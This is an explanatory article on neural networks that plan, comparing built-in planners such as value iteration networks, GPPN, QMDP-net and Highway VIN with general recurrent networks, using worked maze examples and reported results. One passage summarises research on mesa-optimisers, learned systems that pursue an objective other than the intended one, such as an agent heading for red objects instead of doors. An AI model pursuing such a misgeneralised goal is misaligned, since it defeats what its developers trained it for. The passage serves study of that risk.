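# Neural networks with built-in planning, compared with networks that learn to plan on their own

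## What planning is, and how a network can come to do it

Planning is choosing an action by first working out what would follow from it. For decades, game-playing programs planned by procedures that programmers wrote line by line. A neural network is a stack of layers of arithmetic. Training sets its adjustable numbers, the weights, and nobody writes the procedure that the trained weights carry out. Such a system can come to plan in two ways. Engineers can build some or all of a planning procedure into the network or around it, which makes a *built-in planner*. Or they can train a *general network*, made of standard parts with no planning algorithm in them, on problems that seem to need foresight, and find that it behaves as if it plans. If it does so by running a search that neither its architecture nor its training targets specified, that is *emergent search*.

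### One small maze

Suppose a maze has four squares and an exit. The agent, the system that makes the choices, starts on square S. One step left of S is D, a dead end. One step right of S is A. From A, the passage turns a corner to B, which opens onto the exit.

Each square is a *state*, a full description of the situation at one moment, and each step is an *action*. Stepping through the exit earns a *reward* of 1 and ends the attempt; every other step earns 0. The reward is multiplied by a *discount*, written γ, of 0.9 for each step of delay, so an agent that heads straight for the exit earns a discounted reward of 1 from B, 0.9 from A and 0.81 from S. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between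 states make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard formal description of such a problem.

A *model* is something that predicts what follows an action. The floor plan of the maze is a model, since it shows that a step right from S leads to A. Some learned models predict only future values and nothing about the squares.

An agent can master this maze with no model at all. In model-free reinforcement learning, it tries actions, collects rewards and gradually becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward. It learns a reactive policy, which goes right at S because going right has worked, but this policy runs into trouble when the walls move. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) found in *Value Iteration Networks* that standard image-processing networks easily learned to solve a given set of grid mazes but did poorly on new ones. They took this as a sign that such networks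 compute something other than a plan. They also conceded that a reactive policy could in principle match every maze to its best route, given enough training data and a rich enough network. Good play alone therefore cannot prove that a network plans.

### Two families of planning

Dynamic programming updates all the states, over and over, until their values stop changing. Its best-known form is value iteration:

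Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the new value of a square is the best that any single step offers, counting the reward for the step and the discounted old value of wherever it leads. Starting from zeros, the maze settles in four sweeps:

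| Sweep | D | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Information about the exit travels one square per sweep. Once that information has reached every square, an agent on any square only has to step to the neighbour with the highest value. But every sweep visits every state. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, so a computer that updated a million a second would need about three million years for one sweep.

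Forward search evaluates only a small share of the possible states. It starts from the current state, uses a model to predict what each action would lead to and what could follow, and compares the outcomes. Each imagined sequence is called a *rollout*. The result is used only for the current decision, and the next move requires a new search. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with each move of lookahead. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of available moves at about 35 in chess and roughly 180 in Go, so looking three moves ahead in Go already produces almost six million lines of play. A practical search can follow only some of them.

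### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, is the most successful way to search selectively. Świechowski and colleagues report that it raised Go programs from the level of an average amateur to that of an advanced one. It needs only the rules of the game. The algorithm builds a tree of states, recording how often it has tried each action in the tree and the average result.

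Suppose the search has run twice from S, once through each action. The tree has three nodes, the root S and its children D and A. The run through D continued with random moves and reached the exit after eleven steps in all, for a discounted return of about 0.35. The run through A also continued with random moves and took five steps, for a return of 0.66. The third iteration goes as follows.

1. **Select.** From the root, the search takes the action with the highest score Q(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)). Q is the average return so far, N(s) counts visits to the state and N(s, a) counts tries of the action. The first term favours what has worked and the second favours what the search has neglected, with the constant C setting the balance; √2 is the usual first guess. Both actions have one try, so both get a bonus of 1.18, and right wins by 1.83 to 1.53. The search arrives at A, where the tree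 ends.
2. **Expand.** It adds a child of A to the tree, say B.
3. **Evaluate.** It plays random moves from B until the attempt ends. By luck the first move goes through the exit, which makes three steps from S and a return of 0.81. Later systems replace the random play with a network's estimate of the value of B.
4. **Back up.** It passes the result up the path to the root and updates the records there. Going right from S now has two tries and an average of 0.73.

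On the next iteration, the bonus for the neglected left action has grown, so left scores 1.83 against 1.78 for right, and the search tries the dead end again. Over many iterations, such checks become rarer and the tree grows deep only where the returns are good. The search can stop at any time and play the action with the best average or, in many versions, the most tries. It has a known weakness in games full of traps, where a move can look excellent until the search finds the one reply that refutes it.

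Search and learning compensate for each other's weaknesses. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that a network can generalise to positions it wasn't trained on but makes local errors, which a few moves of lookahead can often correct by reaching positions where a win or loss is clear. The survey also cites experiments in which a moderate amount of planning per move worked better than no planning or an exhaustive search.

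### The parts of a general network

Four standard parts recur in the networks that have no built-in planner. A *convolution* slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image or map. It computes each output cell from the corresponding input cell and its neighbours, using the same formula everywhere. A *recurrent* network feeds its state back into itself and uses the same weights at every step. This reuse of weights is called *weight tying*. The *LSTM* (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with a memory cell and three gates. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much of the result to pass on.

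The *ConvLSTM* arranges this memory spatially, as a map. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Convolutional LSTM Network* to forecast rainfall from radar images. Its state is a grid with a small set of memory values in every cell, and each cell updates from the inputs and past states of its neighbours. With a kernel wider than one cell, the region that can influence a given cell widens at every step. When predicting how handwritten digits bounce around a frame, a two-layer version with kernels five cells wide between successive states had an error of 3,734, against 4,783 for a version of similar size in which the only past state each cell used was its own.

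Information in a ConvLSTM therefore spreads across the map step by step, much as the value of the exit spreads through the maze under value iteration. Something like planning could plausibly develop in such a network, but the architecture does not guarantee it. The weights determine what information spreads, and the network could be trained to track rain clouds instead.

To train a loop of this kind, the software unrolls the repeated steps into one long chain of layers with identical weights, runs the input through and measures the error at the end. It then works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error at each step (*backpropagation*), adds up the contributions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this adjustment many thousands of times is called *gradient descent*. In long chains the error signal tends to fade on its way back, and the LSTM's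 memory cell helps to preserve it. The method doesn't depend on what the steps compute, so it works equally well for planning steps, provided that small changes in the weights produce small changes in the output.

### How much the designers supply

Designs differ in how much of the planning people build in and how much the network learns in training. People build in the most when they program a search that calls a network. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) ran as ordinary code and used trained networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. MuZero keeps the programmed search but learns the model it searches.

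Other designers build the planning steps into the network as layers. Tamar and colleagues wrote each sweep of value iteration as a convolution followed by a maximum, and the network learns the rewards and transitions during training. It then plans on a *latent MDP*, a learned internal problem that need not match the real maze. Another network, TreeQN, does something similar with a small tree of simulated moves.

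A third approach has the network repeat its computation but doesn't build in a planning algorithm. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) stacked several ConvLSTMs and ran the stack several times before each move. They called this design Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. DRC(3,3) has three modules in the stack and runs them three times. The designers chose the number of repeats, but the network learns what to do in each pass through training. Recurrent-depth networks also take this approach, applying one block of layers to the same input as many times as the user chooses.

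An ordinary network has the least planning built in. It is a fixed series of different layers that the input passes through once, so any planning it does has to fit into that single pass.

The boundaries between these designs are blurry. Convolution already builds in the assumption that nearby squares matter most, which is true of mazes, and Guez and colleagues acknowledge such "weak but common inductive biases" in their own general network. (An *inductive bias* is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the architecture or training method rather than the data.) Even a built-in planning module may not end up being used for planning. The value iteration module's designers describe it as *capable* of performing approximate value iteration, but we have to inspect the trained network to find out whether it does this. We can be sure of the search without looking inside the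 network only if it is ordinary code.

Engineers can also train a network to imitate a search. They run the search on many positions, record its conclusions and train the network to reproduce them in one pass, which is called *distillation of search*. This method falls outside the range above because the range sorts architectures, while distillation changes the training targets and can use an entirely ordinary network. Whatever the network learns to do internally does not count as emergent, because the planning came from people through the training examples.

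Built-in planners help researchers study general networks in two ways. First, they show what search looks like when it is present. For example, value iteration spreads values outward from the goal, so a researcher can look for a similar pattern inside a DRC. Second, they let researchers test whether the built-in structure was needed. If a general network does as well on the same puzzles, good performance on them does not depend on the built-in algorithm. The general network may not have learned that algorithm, however, since it could have reached the same score by other means.

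### Behaviour and mechanism

"Planning" can describe what a system does or how it does it. Guez and colleagues defined it by behaviour. They asked whether an agent copes with new situations from a vast range of possible ones, learns from relatively little data, and does better when given extra *thinking time*, meaning more computation before it must act but no new information. They defended this choice by asking whether a network that emulated a planner almost perfectly could be said not to plan. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) looks at mechanism instead, and counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser,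 because its designer did the optimising. Both senses are useful if they are kept separate. A network that has passed only tests of behaviour *behaves as if it plans*, while the terms *search* and *optimiser* refer to mechanism and need evidence about what happens inside the network.

The concern about learned optimisers depends on how a network works internally. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well in training, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser. If the network it produces also runs an optimisation process, with an objective of its own, that network is a *mesa-optimiser* (from the Greek for "below"). The term refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it. Its objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training. In their example, an agent learns to reach the doors of mazes in which every door is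 red. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. A reactive policy can also go wrong in a new maze, but a system that searches can find new and effective routes to the wrong goal, even if its programmers never meant it to search. Hubinger and colleagues use TreeQN, which is an optimiser by design, to illustrate what a mesa-optimiser might look like inside, and they suggest that a general network with enough capacity could learn a similar algorithm without being designed to.

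## Value iteration networks: dynamic programming written as convolutions

In the value iteration network (VIN), Tamar and colleagues wrote each sweep of value iteration as a convolution followed by a maximum. A convolution works here because a cell's new value on a grid depends only on nearby cells, and the maximum picks the best action.

### From map to move

The grid version chooses a move in six steps.

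1. The input is a picture of the map in two layers, one marking the obstacles and the other the goal. A small convolutional network turns it into a reward map R, with one number per cell.
2. A convolution reads R together with the current value map V, which starts at zero everywhere. It has a separate kernel for each action and produces a separate output map, or channel, for each. The number at cell x in the channel for action a estimates how good it is to take a from x.
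3. At every cell, the network keeps the largest number across the channels. These maxima form the new value map.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat K times with tied weights. Each repetition is one sweep.
5. The network reads off the channel values at the agent's own cell and ignores the rest of the map. Tamar and colleagues describe this selection as a form of *attention*. It loses little, because those few numbers already summarise what lies in each direction.
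6. A final layer converts them into a probability for each of the eight directions in which the agent can move.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are:

Qₐ(x) = Σ [ wₐ(d) R(x + d) + pₐ(d) Vₙ(x + d) ]

Vₙ₊₁(x) = maxₐ Qₐ(x)

The sum covers the cell itself and its eight neighbours, indexed by the offset d. The weights pₐ(d) replace the discounted transition probabilities in the textbook formula, and the weights wₐ(d) determine which cells' rewards count. The weights need not behave like probabilities, and the channels need not correspond to real moves. The grid networks had ten channels for eight directions, and the final layer learned to map the channels to the directions.

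For the main experiments, Tamar and colleagues trained the network by imitation. They generated 5,000 random maps, computed seven shortest paths on each with an ordinary planning algorithm, and trained the network to reproduce the direction of every step. The training data contained no rewards, values or transition probabilities. Backpropagation through the K sweeps adjusted both the kernels and the layers that produce the reward map.

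### A five-cell corridor

Suppose a corridor has five cells. Entering the last cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, so the reward map is 1 on cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. The discount is 0.9. The kernel for "right" adds the right-hand neighbour's reward to 0.9 times that neighbour's value, and the kernel for "left" does the same with the left-hand neighbour.

In the first sweep, the "right" channel is 1 at cell 4 and 0 at cells 1 to 3, so taking the maximum over the channels gives cell 4 a value of 1 in the value map. The second sweep gives cell 3 a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the third gives cell 2 a value of 0.81, and the fourth gives cell 1 a value of 0.729. If the network stopped after three sweeps, both channels would still be 0 at cell 1, and an agent there would have no reason to prefer right to left.

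With kernels three cells wide, each sweep carries information one cell, so planning for a goal L steps away takes at least L sweeps. Tamar and colleagues used 10 sweeps on maps of 8×8 cells, 20 on 16×16 and 36 on 28×28. They also tried a hierarchical version that first plans on a map shrunk to half size, where each sweep covers twice the distance. It then feeds the values into a full-size planner. At 28×28, this cut sweeps from 36 to 16 and raised the success rate from 97% to 98.1%.

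### Tests on new maps

In the main test, Tamar and colleagues compared VIN with two reactive networks at navigating maps that were not in the training set. One was a five-layer convolutional network (CNN) modelled on DeepMind's Atari-playing network. The other was a fully convolutional network (FCN) whose first kernels spanned the whole map, so that information about the goal could reach every cell at once. An attempt succeeded if the agent reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. The table also gives each network's prediction loss, the share of single moves that differed from the planner's.

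| Map | Success: VIN | CNN | FCN | Prediction loss: VIN | CNN | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 0.4% | 2% | 1% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% | 11% | 13% | 9% |

On the largest maps, the FCN matched the planner's moves more often than VIN did but failed the task almost eight times as often. The loss counts a move as wrong even if it begins an equally short route, so some errors don't make the route longer. Tamar and colleagues concluded that VIN's errors fell on the less important parts of a route, while the reactive networks learned the easy parts but still failed the task as a whole. Accuracy on single moves is therefore a poor measure of whether a network can navigate successfully.

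VIN could also learn by trial and error instead of imitating a planning algorithm's moves. VIN and a CNN were both trained this way, starting with goals one step away and moving on to more distant ones. On new 16×16 maps, VIN reached the goal 82.5% of the time and the CNN 33.1%, although the CNN had twice as many training iterations. On 8×8 maps the gap was small, 90.9% against 86.9%. A typical VIN run may score below 82.5% on the larger maps. When Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018) trained VINs by reinforcement learning for *Value Propagation Networks*, five runs averaged 63.6% on test maps from the same 16×16 set, and only their best results were in line with the original figure.

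Other experiments gave the planner less convenient inputs, such as overhead photographs of Mars. Each photograph covered a 16×16 grid, and a cell counted as an obstacle if it contained a slope of 10 degrees or more. The network received the photographs and example routes but no elevation data or obstacle labels, so it had to learn from the routes what dangerous ground looks like. It succeeded on 84.8% of new images. For comparison, Tamar and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the true obstacle labels and ran an exact planner on its output. This combination succeeded on 90.3%.

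In another experiment, the agent pushed a particle with mass and momentum around obstacles. Value iteration cannot run directly on continuous positions, so the module ran it on a coarse 16×16 grid, and further layers turned the values near the particle into forces. On new layouts, the particle ended at an average distance of 0.35 from the goal, compared with 0.59 for a reactive CNN.

Tamar and colleagues also tested the method on WebNav, a web navigation task with no spatial map. The agent must follow links to the page that a four-sentence query comes from. The site was Wikipedia for Schools, which has over 6,000 pages, and the planning module could plan only on the top two levels of categories, less than 3% of the site. Categories whose wording resembled the query received a high reward. An attempt succeeded if the correct link was among the network's top four choices at every step. Starting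 from the root page, VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries and a purely reactive network on 1,025. Starting from random pages, VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 and the reactive network on 304.

It makes sense that planning helps more from a random page than from the root. On the way down from the root, the wording of each category already indicates which branch to take, so a reactive network does well. From a random page, the agent may first have to climb back up to reach another branch, and a plan helps with that. But the gain is only about one percentage point, and a further trial on the full Wikipedia gave mixed results. VIN's first choice was wrong slightly less often than the reactive network's (50.6% against 52.0%), but the correct link fell outside its top four slightly more often (26.1% against 24.4%).

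### Depth or repetition

VIN is much deeper than the networks it beat, so its advantage could come from depth alone. To check, Tamar and colleagues untied the weights, giving each of the K sweeps its own kernels. The untied network can represent everything the tied one can, since it could simply learn the same kernels K times over. It nevertheless did worse on 16×16 maps, especially when data was scarce:

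| Share of training data | Tied weights | Untied weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

The untied network therefore had the capacity but learned less from the same examples. It had to learn how to pass a value from one cell to the next separately for each sweep, whereas the tied network applies whatever it learns about this to every sweep.

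With a fifth of the data, the untied network still beat the 87.6% scored by the CNN trained on all of it. Much of VIN's lead over that CNN must therefore come from parts of the design other than repetition, such as its depth, the maximum over actions, or a map that stays at full size throughout.

### A planner that cannot represent walls

In a maze, a step right usually moves the agent one cell to the right, but against a wall it leaves the agent where it is. Value iteration handles this with transition probabilities that can differ for every state. Tamar and colleagues' general VIN design allows the transitions to depend on the map, but the grid networks they built learn one set of kernels for every cell of every map, so the transitions can't change next to a wall. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* that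 this "severely limits" what the latent MDP can represent.

The trained network got around the limit through its learned rewards. When Tamar and colleagues plotted the reward map, it was very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The agent can therefore enter any square in the latent MDP, but entering an obstacle carries a large penalty. The best route in this MDP usually matches the best route through the real map, so the agent navigates well by solving a different problem. Tamar and colleagues had suggested such an arrangement when they described the design, but the training data did not prescribe it. The network learned during training which problem its fixed algorithm would solve.

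The same kernels also update every cell, including the goal. In the corridor, cell 5 kept a value of 0 because the attempt ended there. With shared kernels, the value of cell 5 would include the second reward available from stepping back to cell 4 and entering cell 5 again, which would raise the value of cell 4 to 1.81 by the third sweep. The error is harmless here, since right remains the best direction from cells 1 to 4.

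The penalties for walls can do more harm. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 for each step and 0.5 for entering a wall, with no discounting. The planner will go around a wall if the detour adds fewer than about 50 steps, and otherwise go straight through it. On maps of a fixed size, training can make the wall penalty large enough to outweigh the longest detour that occurs. Nardelli and colleagues point out that the same penalty may be too small on a larger map.

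Mazes with long, winding passages expose the problem even at a fixed size. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques (2021) reproduced VIN's near-perfect results on scattered obstacles, then trained it on 4,000 mazes of 15×15 cells. In 24.6% of states, the trained network scored some move into a wall at least as high as some legal move. Not all of these states lead to collisions, because the agent takes only the top-scoring move. The agent also got stuck on false peaks in the value map, and on average it reached the target in only 75.6% of new mazes, with large differences between training runs. Their own network, CALVIN, adds a learned predictor of which moves are available in each cell, so it can rule a move out instead of only lowering its score. CALVIN misordered moves in 1.6% of states and reached the target in 99.0% of new mazes.

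*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, a doctoral thesis by Ishida (2024), describes other ways VIN differs from textbook value iteration. VIN takes the maximum over all moves, including illegal ones. The reward for entering a cell cannot depend on the move that leads there. Rewards and values pass through separate kernels, so neither kernel has to represent the probability of a physical movement.

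### Changing what the network plans on

Several later designs changed the depth or the update rule. Highway VIN and DT-VIN (Wang and colleagues) allow many more sweeps, and Gated Path Planning Networks replace the value iteration update with an LSTM. Others kept the repeated sweep and extended it to problems the original VIN could not represent.

Nardelli and colleagues dealt with walls by making transitions local. Their networks read the map and assign each cell a number p between 0 and 1, which controls how much value can pass through it. A cell with p near 0 is a wall. Their first version, VProp, could still learn to mark obstacles with penalties instead, which brought back the trouble with larger maps. The second, MVProp, spreads only positive rewards, so blocking a cell is the only way to represent a wall. Its update is:

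Vₙ₊₁(x) = max( Vₙ(x), max over neighbours y of [ R(x) + p(x) (Vₙ(y) − R(x)) ] )

When p(x) = 0, the bracket reduces to the cell's own reward, and when p(x) is near 1, almost all of the best neighbour's value passes through. After reinforcement learning, VIN succeeded on 63.6% of the 16×16 maps, VProp on 94.4% and MVProp on 100%. On 64×64 maps, the success rates were 4.0%, 53.2% and 100%. The constraint that helped most prevented the network from using penalties, which had worked well enough on small maps for training to settle on them.

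Road networks have no grid to convolve over, so Niu, Chen and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to graphs in *Generalized Value Iteration Networks*. Each sweep passes values along the graph's edges, with weights that depend on the relative positions of the two points, such as their direction and distance. On a regular grid, the planning module reduces to the original VIN. On irregular graphs with 100 nodes, the new network succeeded 97.3% of the time, compared with 10.3% for a VIN that received the graph as a picture. Another version learned by trial and error on graphs of ten nodes. With 200 sweeps, it completed all 1,000 random trips on a map of Minnesota's highways with 2,642 intersections, and did the same on a New York street map with 5,069, though not always by the shortest route.

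An agent that has a map but doesn't know where it is on the map needs more than a value for each cell. QMDP-net (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) therefore keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible location, and updates it after every move and sensor reading. A value iteration module computes how good each action would be from each location, and the network averages these values, weighted by the belief. On new 29×29 mazes, QMDP-net succeeded 98.0% of the time, against 9.2% for a convolutional network with an LSTM trained on the same demonstrations. The built-in planner made almost no difference when the map stayed the same and only the start and goal varied. In that test, QMDP-net succeeded 98.6% of the time and the other network 98.4%.

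QMDP-net's tied weights also allow it to run more sweeps after training than it used during training. Karkus and colleagues trained it on 30×30 grids with 90 sweeps, then ran it on a 100×101 floor plan of a real laboratory. Its success rate there rose from 40.8% with 90 sweeps to 83.4% with 180 and 94.4% with 450. An untied version, which could not be extended to more sweeps, succeeded 20.0% of the time. On a map of an MIT building, however, QMDP-net's success rate fell from 96.0% with 180 sweeps to 91.4% with 450. Karkus and colleagues explain that the learned model does not necessarily match the real environment and can become fitted to the number of sweeps used in training.

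A model that does not match reality can even work better than an accurate one. QMDP, the algorithm inside QMDP-net, assumes that the agent will know its location after one more step, so it places no value on moving around to find out. With the true model of the 29×29 mazes, QMDP succeeded only 63.2% of the time, because it often left the agent standing still. QMDP-net learned a model that made up for this flaw, even though its training examples were QMDP's own successful runs. (With the failed runs included, it did no better than QMDP.) Karkus and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the true model by hand. Making the penalty for staying put 50 times as large and the penalty for turning right 10 times as large raised QMDP's success rate to 93.0%.

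All these planners need a map or a graph. An Atari screen provides neither, so XLVIN, which Deac, Veličković and colleagues presented in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021), learns its own states. An encoder turns the screen into a list of numbers, and a learned model predicts how each action would change that list. The network expands every action for up to four steps ahead and passes the resulting tree to a graph network, the executor, which combines information from neighbouring states. The executor resembles value iteration because it first learns to reproduce the algorithm's intermediate steps on artificial decision problems, using a method from *Graph neural induction of value iteration* (Deac, Bacon and Tang, 2020). Its weights then stay fixed.

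XLVIN represents each state by many numbers instead of a single value. Deac and colleagues argue that reducing a state to one predicted reward or value creates a bottleneck, because exact value iteration spreads any error in that number and cannot correct it. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 200, XLVIN averaged 199.2 after training on ten attempts. A planner that used single values averaged 117.1, and a model-free network averaged 104.6.

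Deac and colleagues also looked for signs of value iteration inside the trained network, using small mazes for which they could compute the true values. A linear formula recovered these values almost perfectly from the executor's output and explained about 85% of their variation from the encoder's output alone, so much of the information about distance to the goal was present before the planning steps began. In a separate test on artificial problems, they added noise to the inputs. Exact value iteration chose better actions than the executor without noise, but the executor soon did better as the noise increased.

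## Replacing the value iteration step with a general recurrent layer

XLVIN represented each state with many numbers, but its executor still learned from value iteration. Three years earlier, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues had removed value iteration altogether in *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018). They kept the overall structure of a VIN, replaced its update with a standard recurrent layer and tested whether the network could still find its way through mazes.

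### The same loop with a different update

A basic recurrent network adds a weighted copy of its input to a weighted copy of its old state, then passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Lee and colleagues pointed out that a VIN does the same in every cell of the map. Let R[x] stand for the patch of the reward map centred on cell x, and let a dot mean multiplying a patch by a kernel and adding up the results. In this notation, the VIN update shortens to:

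Vₙ₊₁(x) = maxₐ ( wₐ · R[x] + pₐ · Vₙ[x] )

The reward map is the input, the value map is the old state, and the maximum over channels is the nonlinear function. That is an unusual choice of function, and a state of one number per cell is unusually small. Recurrent networks without gates are also hard to train over many steps. Lee and colleagues therefore put an LSTM in place of the maximum:

hₙ₊₁(x), cₙ₊₁(x) = LSTM( w · R[x] + u · hₙ[x], cₙ(x) )

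Here h is each cell's output, a list of 150 numbers that neighbouring cells read, and c is the memory that stays in the cell. The new network, the Gated Path Planning Network (GPPN), doesn't take a maximum over actions, and nothing in it has to represent a value. But it still computes each cell from a local patch, uses the same weights in every cell and at every step, and repeats the step a fixed number of times. It is a form of ConvLSTM, like the modules in DRC.

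The version in the experiments was slightly simpler than the formula. It received the map only at the start, because supplying it again at every step made little difference. It also condensed the outputs in each patch into one number before passing them to the LSTM. Neighbouring cells therefore influenced each other through a single number per step, as in a VIN, but the network learned what that number represented. A version without this bottleneck scored about the same.

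### Results on small mazes

Lee and colleagues generated mazes of 15×15 cells in which every open cell was reachable, then deleted walls at random. The share deleted varied, so some mazes were winding and others almost open. The networks learned from the correct moves at every position. The main score was the share of starting positions from which a network took a shortest route through a new maze.

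The agent moved in one of three ways: in the four compass directions, in eight directions, or by driving forward and turning on the spot. For each network, Lee and colleagues tried up to 25 combinations of kernel width and number of steps and reported the best.

| Training mazes | Four directions: VIN | GPPN | Eight directions: VIN | GPPN | Vehicle: VIN | GPPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | 97.8% | 88.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
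| 25,000 | 93.9% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

With four directions, GPPN's lead over VIN grew from 2.6 percentage points after training on 100,000 mazes to 7.5 after 10,000. This is the opposite of what would be expected if VIN's inductive bias were helpful, because such a bias should matter most when data is scarce. The pattern is less consistent than Lee and colleagues suggest, however. For the vehicle, GPPN's lead shrank from 1.0 points to 0.5 as the data became scarcer. Even with four directions, VIN missed the shortest route about 27 times as often as GPPN after training on 100,000 mazes, but only about four times as often after 10,000. Still, VIN didn't lead in any of the nine comparisons.

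Size alone does not explain GPPN's advantage. An LSTM's gates roughly quadruple the number of weights, so Lee and colleagues gave VIN 600 channels and GPPN 150 to make the networks similar in size. The sizes match only approximately, because the best GPPN for four directions used kernels 11 cells wide and the best VIN used kernels 5 wide. With kernels 3 wide for both, GPPN still led 97.6% to 93.4%. For the vehicle, VIN led 98.4% to 96.4% at that width, and Lee and colleagues could not explain why it did so well.

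Wide kernels help because they carry information across more cells at each step. With kernels 11 cells wide, which carry it five cells per step, GPPN scored 93.0% after five steps, close to VIN's best score of 93.9% after 20. VIN did not benefit from wide kernels in the same way. Its best score with four directions fell to 87.6% at a width of 11, and for the vehicle, training failed completely with some combinations of wide kernels and many steps.

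### An unhelpful bias or a network that is hard to train

Lee and colleagues offered two explanations for VIN's poor performance. The structure of value iteration may not help a network generalise, or VIN may be so hard to train that any benefit is hidden. Their results favour the second explanation. A VIN with wide kernels can represent everything that one with narrow kernels can by setting the outer weights to zero, so the wide-kernel VIN's lower score must come from training.

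VIN also made more errors than GPPN on the mazes it trained on. With 100,000 training mazes, four directions and 20 steps, VIN averaged 93.1% on the training mazes and 94.3% on a separate validation set, so it had not overfitted. GPPN averaged 99.7% on both. VIN's results also depended heavily on the random starting weights. Over seven runs of smaller versions with identical settings, VIN averaged 85.8% with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, while GPPN averaged 98.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

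VIN's inability to represent walls could also explain its errors on the training mazes. To remove that limit, Lee and colleagues built Hyper-VIN, in which another network reads the map and predicts a separate kernel for every cell. Hyper-VIN can carry out exact value iteration, but gradient descent failed to find a good planning algorithm. In the same seven-run test, Hyper-VIN averaged 75.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, which was worse than the ordinary VIN. Exact value iteration, programmed by hand, scored 94.2%.

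GPPN outperformed exact value iteration in a comparison where all the methods ran for 20 steps. Value iteration probably missed the positions more than 20 steps from the goal, while GPPN's wide kernels could carry information much further in the same number of steps. GPPN's lead therefore does not mean that it learned a better algorithm.

The vehicle results are more surprising. VIN averaged 97.8%, even with kernels only 3 wide, while exact value iteration scored 85.1%. The trained VIN therefore cannot have been reproducing the exact algorithm sweep for sweep. Exact value iteration needs a sweep for every turn as well as every move forward, and VIN may have learned a latent MDP that skips the turns.

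### Longer routes reverse the result

The averages in these tests say little about long routes. Every reachable cell counted as a starting position, and most starting positions were fairly close to the goal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, sorted the results by the length of the shortest route. They used Lee and colleagues' set-up with the vehicle, on mazes of 25×25 cells, and ran the networks at several depths up to 300 layers. Each repetition of the update counts as one layer. The table gives each network's best success rate at 30, 60, 150 or 300 layers, where success means reaching the goal by any route within a step limit. (The two highway designs started at 60.)

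| Network | Route of 1–60 steps | 60–130 steps | 130–230 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPPN | 99.1% | 28.9% | 2.8% |
| VIN | 98.8% | 49.3% | 7.9% |
| VIN with skip connections | 97.9% | 63.0% | 17.5% |
| Highway VIN | 98.7% | 92.3% | 90.1% |

Even the original VIN beat GPPN on the longer routes. At 150 layers, however, VIN failed on almost all routes, including short ones, because the error signal no longer reached the early layers in usable form. GPPN still solved 95.4% of the short routes at 300 layers, but the extra layers did not improve its performance on long ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPPN, with less bias towards planning, tends to learn patterns that suit short routes.

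A standard remedy for fading error signals is the *skip connection*, a shortcut that carries information past several layers. The third row of the table shows that shortcuts alone helped only a little, and at 300 layers that network failed completely. Highway VIN combines them with other changes. It groups the layers into blocks, and each block works as follows:

1. The first layer performs an ordinary sweep of value iteration.
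2. In the remaining layers, each cell updates its value from a randomly chosen action instead of the best one. This spreads the error signal across more of the map.
3. A filter compares each resulting value with the one from the ordinary sweep and keeps the higher, so that bad random choices do no harm.
4. The block outputs a weighted average of the values from all its layers, which provides the shortcut.

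The random choices occur only in training. Afterwards, every layer takes the best action. Removing either the filter or the random choices lowered the success rate on the 25×25 mazes.

### DT-VIN and very deep planning

The same group went further with the Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN), which has up to 5,000 layers. In this design, Wang and colleagues returned to the idea behind Hyper-VIN and computed a separate kernel for every cell from the map:

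Vₙ₊₁(x) = maxₐ Σ T(x, a, d) [ R(x + d) + Vₙ(x + d) ]

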